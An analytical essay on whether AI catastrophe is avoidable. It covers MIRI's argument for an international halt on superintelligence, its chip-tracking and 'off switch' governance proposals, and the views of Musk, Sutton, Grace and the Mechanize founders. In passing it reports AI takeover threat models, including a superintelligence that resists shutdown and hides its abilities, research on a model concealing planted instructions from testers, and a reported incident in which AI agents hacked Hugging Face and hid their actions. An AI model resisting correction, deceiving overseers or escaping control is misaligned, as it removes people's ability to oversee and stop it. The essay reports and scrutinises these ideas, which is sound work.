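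Bensinger then listed several things the title might mean and marked each as true or false. He marked as true the claim that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in the institute's decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low. A plurality can be less than half, and the weighting gives senior people more influence on the result, so this tells us little about the rest of the staff. He marked as false the claim that MIRI required its researchers to share the pessimism or to think in terms of dignity. He also said it was "obviously" false that the institute had given up on reducing the risk, or had made pessimism so much a part of its identity that it would ignore good news.

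He supported this with the history of Soares's estimates. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares later raised his estimate to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. He lowered it again when the politics got worse and he decided that some of the people he had met there understood the problem less well than he had thought. If MIRI's leaders had once become more optimistic in response to events, they could presumably do so again.

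Since Yudkowsky and Soares approved the comment, it is good evidence of what they believed and intended. It is weaker evidence that the post had made this clear. The questioner wasn't fully satisfied, and asked what Yudkowsky wanted other researchers to do if he thought nearly every approach to alignment would fail but didn't want them to quit or join MIRI. Some people felt they had been "hung out to dry". Bensinger suggested trying new approaches to alignment, finding ways to make AI systems easier to understand, resolving the field's main disagreements, and building teams that could exploit a breakthrough if one came. He conceded that MIRI was overdue for a post explaining its strategy.

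### The five-person survey

Bensinger cited a survey he had run in May 2021, described in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), to show that MIRI's staff did not all think success was nearly impossible. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The second question asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

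The median of the five is 70%, compared with 30% for all respondents, so they were very worried even by the standards of their field. Three of them still gave about a one-in-three chance of avoiding this particular disaster, while the other two put that chance below 5%.

Five people are too few to show much more than that. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey, and the ones who answered may have been unusually gloomy or cheerful. Others at MIRI may have replied without naming their employer. The answers were nearly a year old when Bensinger cited them, though he didn't think the range of views had changed much.

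The question doesn't measure the probability of extinction either. One respondent pointed out that the future could be far better than the present and still drastically worse than it might have been, so someone could answer 70% and have a lower P(doom). The question also leaves out doom from causes other than AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

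The survey's first question, which Bensinger didn't cite in his comment, bears more directly on whether action could help. Respondents estimated how likely the same loss was as a result of humanity not doing enough technical safety research. For comparison, they could imagine ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. One person answered 98% to this question and 96% to the other. This respondent thought disaster nearly certain but blamed it almost entirely on a shortage of research, which is different from thinking the problem insoluble. Still, nobody in 2021 could have supplied two million researcher-years.

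### "Play to your outs"

Many readers accepted that Yudkowsky wanted them to keep trying but found his framing dispiriting. One commenter wrote that, on an emotional level, helping humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up", and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for survival. Another reader later said the post had caused months of poor mental health, and Bensinger apologised for the distress. But a third said it had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment, because they realised they couldn't leave it to the experts. These individual reports don't show whether the post discouraged more people than it recruited.

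Ben Garfinkel decided to publish *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) after reading the post, because he thought the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon was wrong and would do a lot of damage if the community adopted it. He questioned whether Yudkowsky's record of predictions deserved so much trust.

Jeffrey Ladish proposed the best-known alternative slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He recommended a habit of good players of the card game Magic: The Gathering. When they are far behind, they work out which draws could still win them the game, called "outs", and play so as to win if they get one. Trying to limit the damage instead usually just means losing more slowly.

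Ladish thought "playing to your outs" was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name. A card player who plays to her outs knows that she will probably lose, but keeps trying to win until the game is over. In AI safety, this might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, such as a promising approach to alignment, an exceptionally talented researcher or a policy that would buy time. Ladish admitted to not knowing of any yet.

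Ladish's commenters warned that people who mistake the outs they can think of for the only ones may take desperate gambles and ruin better chances they hadn't noticed. Nobody can list all the ways humanity could survive, as a Magic player can list the cards left in her deck. One commenter also worried that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would get in each other's way. Another defended dignity as a tool for comparing plans, because it may still be possible to see that one plan is more dignified than another when both seem to have a 0% chance of saving the world.

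Ladish replied that having too few good plans was a bigger problem than having too many dangerous ones, and that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly say that every plan would fail. The commenters' worry still seems reasonable. Yudkowsky had spent much of his post arguing against desperate schemes, and Ladish's slogan could easily encourage such schemes among people who hadn't read the warnings attached to it.

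Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had overlooked an option. One argued that if alignment was going to fail, the solution was to make sure nobody built AGI, and that a serious attempt to do this through government policy had a better than even chance of working. Others replied that lawmakers would struggle to define AGI research, that rival states would suspect each other of cheating, and that campaigners hadn't even managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a tiny Dutch nonprofit less than a year old, reported that its articles in leading newspapers had already helped it get a meeting with the head of a parliamentary committee. MIRI itself moved towards the first reader's view, reporting in its April 2024 newsletter that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments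 would agree to stop AGI development.

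## How can MIRI expect catastrophe and still campaign for an international halt?

MIRI expects a catastrophe because it thinks that companies will probably build superintelligence soon and that superintelligence would kill everyone. It campaigns for an international halt because it thinks governments could still stop the companies.

MIRI's argument has four steps:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.
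2. Researchers won't learn how to align it before companies are able to build it.
3. So nobody should build it until researchers have learned how.
4. Governments could prevent anyone from building it.

Someone who accepted all of this except the claim about governments would be close to believing that doom can no longer be averted, so MIRI's hope depends almost entirely on politics.

### Why MIRI thinks superintelligence would be fatal

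Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects. MIRI argues that this takes persistence, because plans keep running into obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics whenever its opponent interferes but never stops playing to win. A much more capable system with the same persistence would treat a person who tries to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle, whatever the goal is.

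MIRI expects an AI to end up with the wrong goal. Engineers adjust a huge network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste kept our ancestors well fed but stopped being a reliable guide to what to eat once people invented junk food.

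MIRI illustrates why people would lose a conflict with such a system by imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. They would get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, since faster thought doesn't make cells grow faster, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments. They could harm people without hating them, just as builders putting up a car park destroy the crabgrass on the site without hating it.

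Much of this is argument by analogy. Evolution shows that a simple target can produce goals nobody intended, but not that AI training must do so, and MIRI says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. The experiments it cites are suggestive. In one, Anthropic researchers showed that a model could hide secret instructions from its testers, but the researchers had planted the instructions. The events of July 2026 are better evidence because nobody planned them. Gioino reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. That supports MIRI's view that capable systems can pursue aims their makers didn't choose, but it doesn't come close to showing that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

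### Why MIRI doesn't want anyone to try

MIRI expects that alignment is possible in principle and that AI could be built without these defects, but regards this as a long-term hope.

MIRI expects catastrophe mainly because engineers normally learn by building something, watching it go wrong and fixing it, and that wouldn't work with a powerful AI. Tests on a weak AI don't show what a strong one would do once it had a real chance to take over, just as giving someone power in a board game while you watch doesn't show whether they would abuse high office. The first real test would come when the system was already powerful enough to kill everyone, so nobody would get a second try.

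MIRI also does not think that a well-funded crash programme would help. Whoever ran it would have to distinguish the few experts who can recognise a deadly proposal from the many people with strong incentives to oversell their own. The organisation would also have to be willing to reject every proposal, at least at first. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

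This is why MIRI objects to careful builders as well as reckless ones. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and concluded that everyone dying was still by far the most likely outcome. MIRI thinks superintelligence would kill its maker along with everyone else, so it sees no benefit in a responsible company or a democratic government building it first, as many people who worry about AI want.

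### The "if" in the book's title

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, though it can sound like a prophecy. It doesn't imply that anyone will build superintelligence, just as "If anyone jumps off this roof, they'll die" doesn't imply that anyone will jump.

The full thesis covers only a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques", as Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, quotes it. So humanity could survive if nobody builds superintelligence, or if somebody builds it much later with a far better understanding of what they are doing.

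*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a conditional claim. They also expect companies to keep building unless somebody stops them, but that is a separate prediction. Without the condition, the claim would be that doom can no longer be averted.

The last part of the book is about what people can do. In a chapter called "Shut It Down", Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an international authority monitor every large collection of advanced chips. They suggest a limit so low that nobody could legally keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring.

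The final chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", discusses nuclear war. After the Second World War, many well-informed people expected another world war, fought with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this expectation was foolish, and they give much of the credit for avoiding such a war to people who understood the danger and worked to prevent it.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that a disaster can be avoided partly because people feared it, but it is weaker evidence that a halt would work. Governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and then refrained from using them, whereas MIRI's halt would require governments not to build superintelligence at all. Everyone could also see what a nuclear bomb did to a city, while a superintelligence in development might look like just an extremely profitable product until very late.

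### From research to campaigning

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that Earth would never coordinate well enough for a halt. In March 2023 he called for one anyway, in an article for TIME. Other researchers and public figures had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

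The article already contained most of what MIRI now proposes. Governments would track every advanced AI chip sold, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. The sentence about air strikes got most of the attention, and Yudkowsky later explained on Twitter that he hadn't been proposing the first use of nuclear weapons.

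MIRI itself followed in 2024, when it made policy and communication its priorities. MIRI (2024) wrote in a briefing that human survival probably depended on delaying superintelligence "as soon as we can for as long as necessary".

MIRI's loss of hope in alignment research could have been enough to make it campaign for a halt, even with little faith in governments. Suppose it had once given alignment research a 10% chance of succeeding in time and a halt a 5% chance. If it then cut its estimate for alignment to 1%, a halt would become the better bet, still at 5%. MIRI said in 2024 that it had also become relatively more hopeful about governments.

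By late 2025, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It added that nobody yet knew how much action this would lead to.

### The off switch

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance recommends that governments first build an "off switch", the technical systems, laws and institutions they would need to shut down dangerous AI projects. This is less drastic than a halt, which would be a later decision to use the switch.

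To build the off switch, governments would find out who is doing advanced AI work and where the necessary chips are. They would restrict the work to a limited number of secure sites, where inspectors could monitor it. They would also settle in advance who can order a shutdown and what happens next. MIRI expects that without this preparation, any response to an emergency would get stuck in confusion and arguments over jurisdiction.

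Countries could agree to track powerful AI and build an off switch for it even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. A government that worries mainly about terrorists making biological weapons would also want to know who has powerful AI. An off switch could be useful in smaller emergencies too, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic, or AI systems getting stuck in loops and clogging up the internet. MIRI hopes these other uses will win support from people who would reject a full ban. The infrastructure could take years to build, so MIRI wants countries to start before anyone has agreed to a halt.

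MIRI thinks an accident might persuade governments to use the switch. They might agree to a short pause, which would give them time to negotiate a long one. The United States could pause alone if it was confident that no rival had dangerous systems yet, and use its pause as leverage. MIRI thinks an international pause would be safer and probably easier to win support for. But there may be no warning before the fatal accident, so MIRI would rather governments didn't wait for a warning.

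Under a long moratorium, people could still use narrow AI systems, for example to work on problems in biology and medicine. Researchers would have time to learn how AI systems work and how to make them safe, and societies could adapt to lost jobs and new weapons.

### How inspectors could check for cheating

A halt would have to be lasting, global and enforceable, and governments that distrust each other would each want proof that the others were complying. The best method MIRI offers is to track the chips used to train AI. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. MIRI warns that tracking would become much less promising if this supply chain expands before governments act.

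In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the proposed limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site.

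A limit on computing power wouldn't be enough by itself, because training methods improve. Suppose new methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After five years, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could do what would once have taken 32 times as much, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and could therefore train something better than GPT-4. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow down the research, and eventually the limit might apply to home computers.

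Research is much harder to police than chips, because an inspector can count the machines in a data centre, but a new training method might exist only in a few people's heads. MIRI suggests restricting the publication of methods that would let someone build superintelligence with far less computing power, and steering key researchers towards safer work. Many scientists would presumably hate this, and a country could cheat by letting its researchers carry on in secret. Those researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, which is one reason to set the limit so low.

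In 2025, the governance team thought its proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away. The team also said that AI progress could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

A halt also raises the question of what to do about a country that refuses to comply. In an October 2026 podcast interview reported by Gioino, Soares compared the problem with American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites. He said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. Canada is an easier case because it has no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start the sort of war that MIRI also wants to prevent. It is therefore very important that both countries join willingly. Once they have, threats are likely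 to work better on smaller countries.

MIRI has some evidence that China might join a halt. In a memo updated in October 2026, it collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and concluded that China had signalled since at least 2017 that it was willing to engage on global AI governance. Engaging on governance is a much smaller commitment than admitting foreign inspectors to data centres, so the memo is better evidence that talks could start than that they would succeed.

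### The four trajectories

MIRI defends its preference for a halt by comparing four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In a comparison published in May 2025, its governance team considered how well each response would protect people from losing control of AI, from terrorists and others who misuse it, from war between great powers, and from permanent dictatorship.

| Trajectory | What governments do | MIRI's verdict |
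|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | They jointly build the means to stop AI development, and probably use it | The best protection, if it is global and lasts |
| US national project | Washington races to build superintelligence before any other country | Too dangerous: the AI would end up with the power, and rivals might attack first |
| Light touch | They leave most decisions to the companies | Too dangerous: it does nothing about loss of control, and openly released models could help terrorists |
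| Threat of sabotage | They threaten or attack each other's AI projects | Unreliable: countries might miss a dangerous project or start a war |

MIRI described the world of April 2026 as similar to the light-touch trajectory. The trajectory in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects comes closest to a halt, since fear of attack might also keep AI from becoming too powerful. But each country would have to spot dangerous projects in time, and some might still build risky systems for economic reasons. MIRI suggests that agreements to let other countries monitor AI projects could help, and cites the naval treaty of 1922 and the START treaties on nuclear weapons as precedents. With enough monitoring and agreed limits, this trajectory would begin to closely resemble a halt.

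The comparison is a bit lopsided, because MIRI judges the halt mostly by what it would achieve if governments kept to it, and the alternatives by how they could go wrong. A halt that one country secretly broke might be worse than no halt, because only the least scrupulous government would still be building. MIRI's judgment of an American project also depends on how hard it thinks alignment is. Someone who thought American engineers had an even chance of aligning a superintelligence might prefer that gamble to letting China build one first.

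Giving an international body so much control over a technology could also be dangerous. MIRI accepts that any safe route probably leaves fewer parties in charge of AI. It thinks the risk of dictatorship is fairly low if many countries build the off switch together, and higher if a halt comes only after one country has gained a decisive advantage.

### Why MIRI thinks there is still time to act

MIRI puts the point of no return at the moment somebody achieves superintelligence. Nobody has yet, so on this view people can still avert the catastrophe.

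It might be hard to tell when catastrophe could no longer be averted. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively or until people had come to depend on it. Governments could therefore still be negotiating when it was too late. For this reason, MIRI rejects waiting to see what happens.

MIRI places the point of no return at the building of a superintelligence, but its own warnings suggest that the last realistic chance to act may also come earlier. MIRI says that AI is becoming part of the world economy in ways that will make it increasingly costly to shut down, and that the time for keeping critical infrastructure independent of AI is plausibly running out. In a late 2026 memo, MIRI warned that AI agents will probably soon be self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control. Even if such an agent were not a superintelligence, an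 off switch that works by closing known data centres might not stop it.

MIRI's leaders still talk as though catastrophe lies ahead. In a September 2026 post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a year in which AI agents had broken out onto the internet and hacked other companies. They then asked where to go from there and told readers that "we need all hands on deck".

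Soares was just as grim and just as active in his October interview with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*. He gave a better-than-even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. That isn't directly comparable with MIRI's estimate of over 90%, because his has a deadline and presumably allows for the chance that governments act, while MIRI's has no deadline and assumes that they don't act aggressively.

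He stopped saving for retirement about a decade ago, years before most people had heard of the danger, but he has spent the time since then trying to prevent the catastrophe. "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality," he told Thompson, and he said he didn't think it was inevitable. If disaster did come, he wanted people to be lobbying their governments for treaties when it struck. He was adapting a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis, who had hoped people would be playing tennis rather than cowering under desks when the atomic bomb came.

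He even found some hope in the attack on Hugging Face, because it had demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm. When Thompson asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling the chips.

### Whether the world has enough time

MIRI has serious doubts about its own plan. It says that alignment could take several generations of researchers and that it seems "extremely unlikely" that the world has that much time. In the same document, MIRI says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

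How well these statements fit together depends on what MIRI assumes. It may mean that the world doesn't have generations to spare if companies carry on as they are. In that case the statements don't conflict, because a halt is meant to provide that time. Or it may be allowing for everything governments might do, in which case it thinks a long enough halt is possible but extremely unlikely. MIRI doesn't say which it means. Both readings are compatible with a very high P(doom), and neither means that nothing can work.

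Even a successful treaty might not last long enough. If the halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, it would be about 78%. A collapse after 30 years wouldn't necessarily be fatal, because researchers might have learned enough by then. But MIRI needs governments to keep their agreement through many elections, wars and changes of leadership, while the economic rewards for breaking it keep growing.

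MIRI also says that even clear proof of danger might not give governments the political will for a halt, and that if one careful company stops, its less careful competitors can carry on. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before world leaders began to coordinate a response.

### Taking the case to the public

If a lack of political will is the main obstacle, MIRI can make a halt more likely by persuading people. But expecting failure could itself be an obstacle, as Critch warned Yudkowsky in 2021. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed whether resignation is part of the danger, along with chip tracking and an agreement between the United States and China.

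In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a cinema video and outdoor advertisements in New York. Bourgon said that the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and that the campaign would let people see what companies were signing them up for and refuse.

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. The video appeals to viewers' feelings about human extinction, which nearly everyone already opposes, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Neither the video nor the website defines superintelligence, and rcc guessed that many viewers would confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Another commenter thought the advertisement was fine, since plenty of people already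 distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone.

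## Who says that it is already too late?

Hardly anyone says, consistently and under their own name, that an AI catastrophe is certain and that nothing can prevent it. A search of English-language news reports, interviews, essays and forum threads, mostly from 2022 to 2026, found some people who think catastrophe is nearly certain but still recommend ways to avoid it, and others who think nobody can stop the technology but expect it to turn out well. The search may have missed people who write in other languages or post mainly on social media. It would also tend to miss the most thorough fatalists, who have little reason to write about AI.

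### The closest claims

Among well-known people, Yudkowsky came closest with his "Death with Dignity" post, though even then he wanted people to keep working.

One of the bluntest statements is in a collection of more than 150 predictions by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, which asked people in 2023 how AI would have changed life by 2040. One respondent wrote that AI speeds up many threatening processes and that "it is too late to stop it". The respondent expected war, pandemics and global warming to kill billions of people within a few decades, leaving a tenth of today's population, and added, "This all seems inevitable to me." But the respondent also expected humans to survive, with fascists running nearly every government, and described AI as making other troubles worse. This would count as AI doom only if the survivors also died or permanently lost control to AI.

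A writer on LessWrong made the claim about AI itself, arguing that competition between companies, countries or ideologies makes alignment impossible. "I'm explaining why we're already doomed," the writer told critics, and compared the situation to an asteroid whose course nobody can change. In another exchange, apparently the same writer asked why people were still building AI, and said that even a 10% chance of being right would make it "madness" to carry on. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because someone can call a thing mad without believing that anyone can prevent it, but asking why people continue makes more sense if they might stop.

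Several recent warnings are conditional, even though they sound like claims that doom can no longer be averted. *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports a warning by the Montreal researcher David Krueger that applies if an AI slowdown doesn't go far enough. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) covers Hinton's warning in November, which applies if people can't control AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

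An AI safety researcher's essay, *Have we already lost?* (2026), answers no. It defines the point of no return as the moment when doom becomes likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. By that definition, the point of no return could pass while a president or a chief executive was still able to prevent the catastrophe. The author had nevertheless become more pessimistic since 2024, partly because companies seemed unlikely to keep their voluntary safety commitments.

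Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) is at least 99%, looks like a better candidate, but he thinks that safety methods with no guarantee of success may still be better than nothing, according to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. The article is more skeptical of such methods than he is and calls for a global pause.

### Mechanize and the stream

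The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, come much closer to saying that everything is settled. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

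Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero.

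The essay answers two obvious counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas can largely replace it, and they could do without human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and his co-founders think AI that can do every job will be as hard to resist as nuclear weapons were, because any country that refuses it will quickly fall behind.

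The double inventions show that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when governments try to stop everyone, because nobody tried to stop Hall or Héroult.

The essay predicts medical cures, longer lives and new kinds of joy, not a catastrophe, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The founders' company sells automation, so it has an obvious interest in telling people that resistance is pointless. Even if the essay is right, the locked-in claim also requires that a fully automated economy will kill people or permanently take control away from them, and that no choice about its design, ownership or laws could prevent this.

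In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of their determinism but doubts that the result will be pleasant. If governments no longer need their citizens' work, those citizens will depend on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they have left, and Keller thinks neither is reliable. This forecast is gloomier, but humans would still be in control, even if rulers neglected everyone else.

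In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the determinism itself and argues that people can influence which technologies they develop first. Barnett may once have been more sympathetic to this view. Kulveit compared Barnett's essay with an earlier piece in which Barnett described a bad AI scenario that people might still disrupt, for instance by using AI for forecasting, but admitted missing much of what Barnett wrote in between.

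### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), made an even broader claim in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks it is inevitable that digital intelligence or augmented humans will succeed humanity as it is now, and gives four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
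2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These steps have no dates, so Sutton could be right even if succession took centuries. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that humanity has no common plan for everything. People could still agree not to build one technology while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

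Sutton says that succession could turn out well or badly, and encourages people to think positively about it. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. But he says that people should try to make the future good, and that any change should be voluntary. His argument would support the claim that doom is locked in only if he showed that AI rather than augmented humans will take over, and that nobody can influence how AI treats people or whether people keep any control.

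### Musk's ride

In July 2026 Elon Musk told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, and that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). This is very close to saying that doom is probable and unstoppable, since the permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe even if everyone lives in luxury. But Musk doesn't see it as doom. He expects an "age of amazing abundance" and said that perhaps nobody should press a stop button even if there were one.

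He had been moving toward this view for a while. Fortune (2025) reported that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Elon Musk whether he still saw a 10–20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. Musk replied that in the long run everyone is dead, and that if the universe ends as a thin grey soup, what matters is the journey. Minton Beddoes pointed out that ten years isn't very long, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. Musk answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," although a passenger can choose not to board a rocket.

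Musk wasn't consistent about this. In the same conversation he said that people can try to minimise the probability of a bad outcome. (The transcript attributes this line to the interviewer, but the speaker goes on to describe creating OpenAI.) Fortune (2026) reports that he also wanted the leading AI companies to hold a safety call every few weeks and to have their most advanced models reviewed before release. He could say that doom is locked in only if he thought that such measures were useless and that the loss of control was certain and permanent.

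His reason for thinking AI is unstoppable is also odd. He says he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split off from it, and that this accidentally sped AI up, so "all roads lead to acceleration". But if founding one company sped AI up, people's decisions do affect how fast it arrives.

### The race argument

People who are much more frightened of AI than Musk often say that competition rules out restraint. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collected objections of this kind. The blogger Scott Alexander had raised the danger that careful American companies would slow down and lose an arms race to more reckless people elsewhere. Others thought slowing down was futile, because "you'll probably just die a few years later".

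The arms-race objection doesn't fit with unavoidable doom, because it assumes that who wins matters. As Grace summarises it, the winner's competence determines whether the world survives, and the winner's values determine what happens afterwards. If superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, there would be nothing to gain from winning. A race makes catastrophe unavoidable only if none of the competitors can build superintelligence safely and no treaty, scientific obstacle or change of heart will end the race in time.

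The futility objection comes closer, but it depends on nobody being able to use the extra years to make AI safe.

### Is a delay that can't last for ever worth anything?

Grace suspected that much of this comes from a bad mental habit in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". People treat a delay that can't last for ever as no delay, and a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless. Grace gave this idea only one paragraph, calling it a "weak guess" and very possibly unfair, but readers can easily check whether a particular argument makes this mistake.

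Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 5% chance that researchers learn how to make it safe. For simplicity, assume that the two never happen in the same year. Somebody is then certain to build superintelligence eventually, and the chance that the safety method comes first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If restrictions cut the yearly chance of building superintelligence to 5%, somebody will still build it eventually, but the chance that the safety method comes first rises to 50%.

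If researchers have no chance of ever finding a safe method, the restrictions only postpone the catastrophe, from an average of 5 years away to an average of 20. So the locked-in claim requires both that nobody can stop AI forever and that nothing useful can happen during the delay.

A protest group that planned to blockade OpenAI's entrance in 2024 made an argument of the kind Grace had in mind. It put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. One of its organisers explained that failures would build up at some unknown rate and, over a long enough period, push the risk past 99%. Any constant risk eventually does this, but it takes 44 years at 10% a year and about 460 years at 1%. The organiser also had other reasons for expecting AGI to be lethal, but still thought people could prevent extinction by not building it.

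Grace also gave examples of technologies that were delayed despite economic pressure to develop them. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

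These cases show that a valuable technology can be delayed for years, though they are not very similar to AI in 2026. Penicillin was delayed because people neglected it, and nobody is neglecting AI. Barnett and colleagues would presumably add that neither drug offered a country a quick and overwhelming advantage over its rivals. But they accept that delay may be possible, so they disagree with Grace partly about whether it would be desirable. They think it would be bad because people would wait longer for cures.

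Grace has a better argument against people who think that AI is both deadly and economically irresistible. If superintelligence would probably kill whoever switched it on, it is at least as useless to its makers as a machine that sprays excrement in your eyes, which needs no ban because nobody wants one. So the pressure to build superintelligence depends on its builders believing that they will survive, or caring more about what they get before they die. Grace accepts that they might be very committed to such a mistake.

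None of the positions below combines a near-certain catastrophe with the view that no action is worth trying.

| Position | Estimated risk | Can action still change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99% to 99.99%, depending on the source | Perhaps slightly, since imperfect safety methods may be better than nothing |
| MIRI | Over 90% for extinction without an aggressive policy response | Yes, if governments halt development |
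| Musk | Up to 20% for extinction, but loss of human control is likely | Nobody can stop AI, but companies can make it safer |
| Sutton | No figure; succession could be good or bad | People can't prevent succession but should try to make the future good |
| Barnett and colleagues | No figure; they expect the benefits to far exceed the costs | People may delay full automation but can't prevent it |

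## How often does public debate confuse the two positions?

Nobody seems to have measured how often public debate confuses the two positions. Researchers have analysed thousands of news articles about AI, but they have sorted them by topic, mood or speaker, not by whether the writer treats a likely catastrophe as an unavoidable one. Examples of the confusion are easy to find, but a handful can't show how common it is, and anyone who looks for them will find more than an ordinary reader would come across.

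### What content analyses have counted

The biggest studies of AI news sort articles by type of risk and count them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from six countries, nearly 8,000 of them American, using a standard list of AI risks compiled at MIT. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) did something similar for 27 countries, and existential risks came fifth of its six categories, ahead of environmental ones. These counts don't separate the two positions, because an article about extinction goes into the same category whether it quotes someone who thinks a treaty would prevent it or someone who thinks nothing would.

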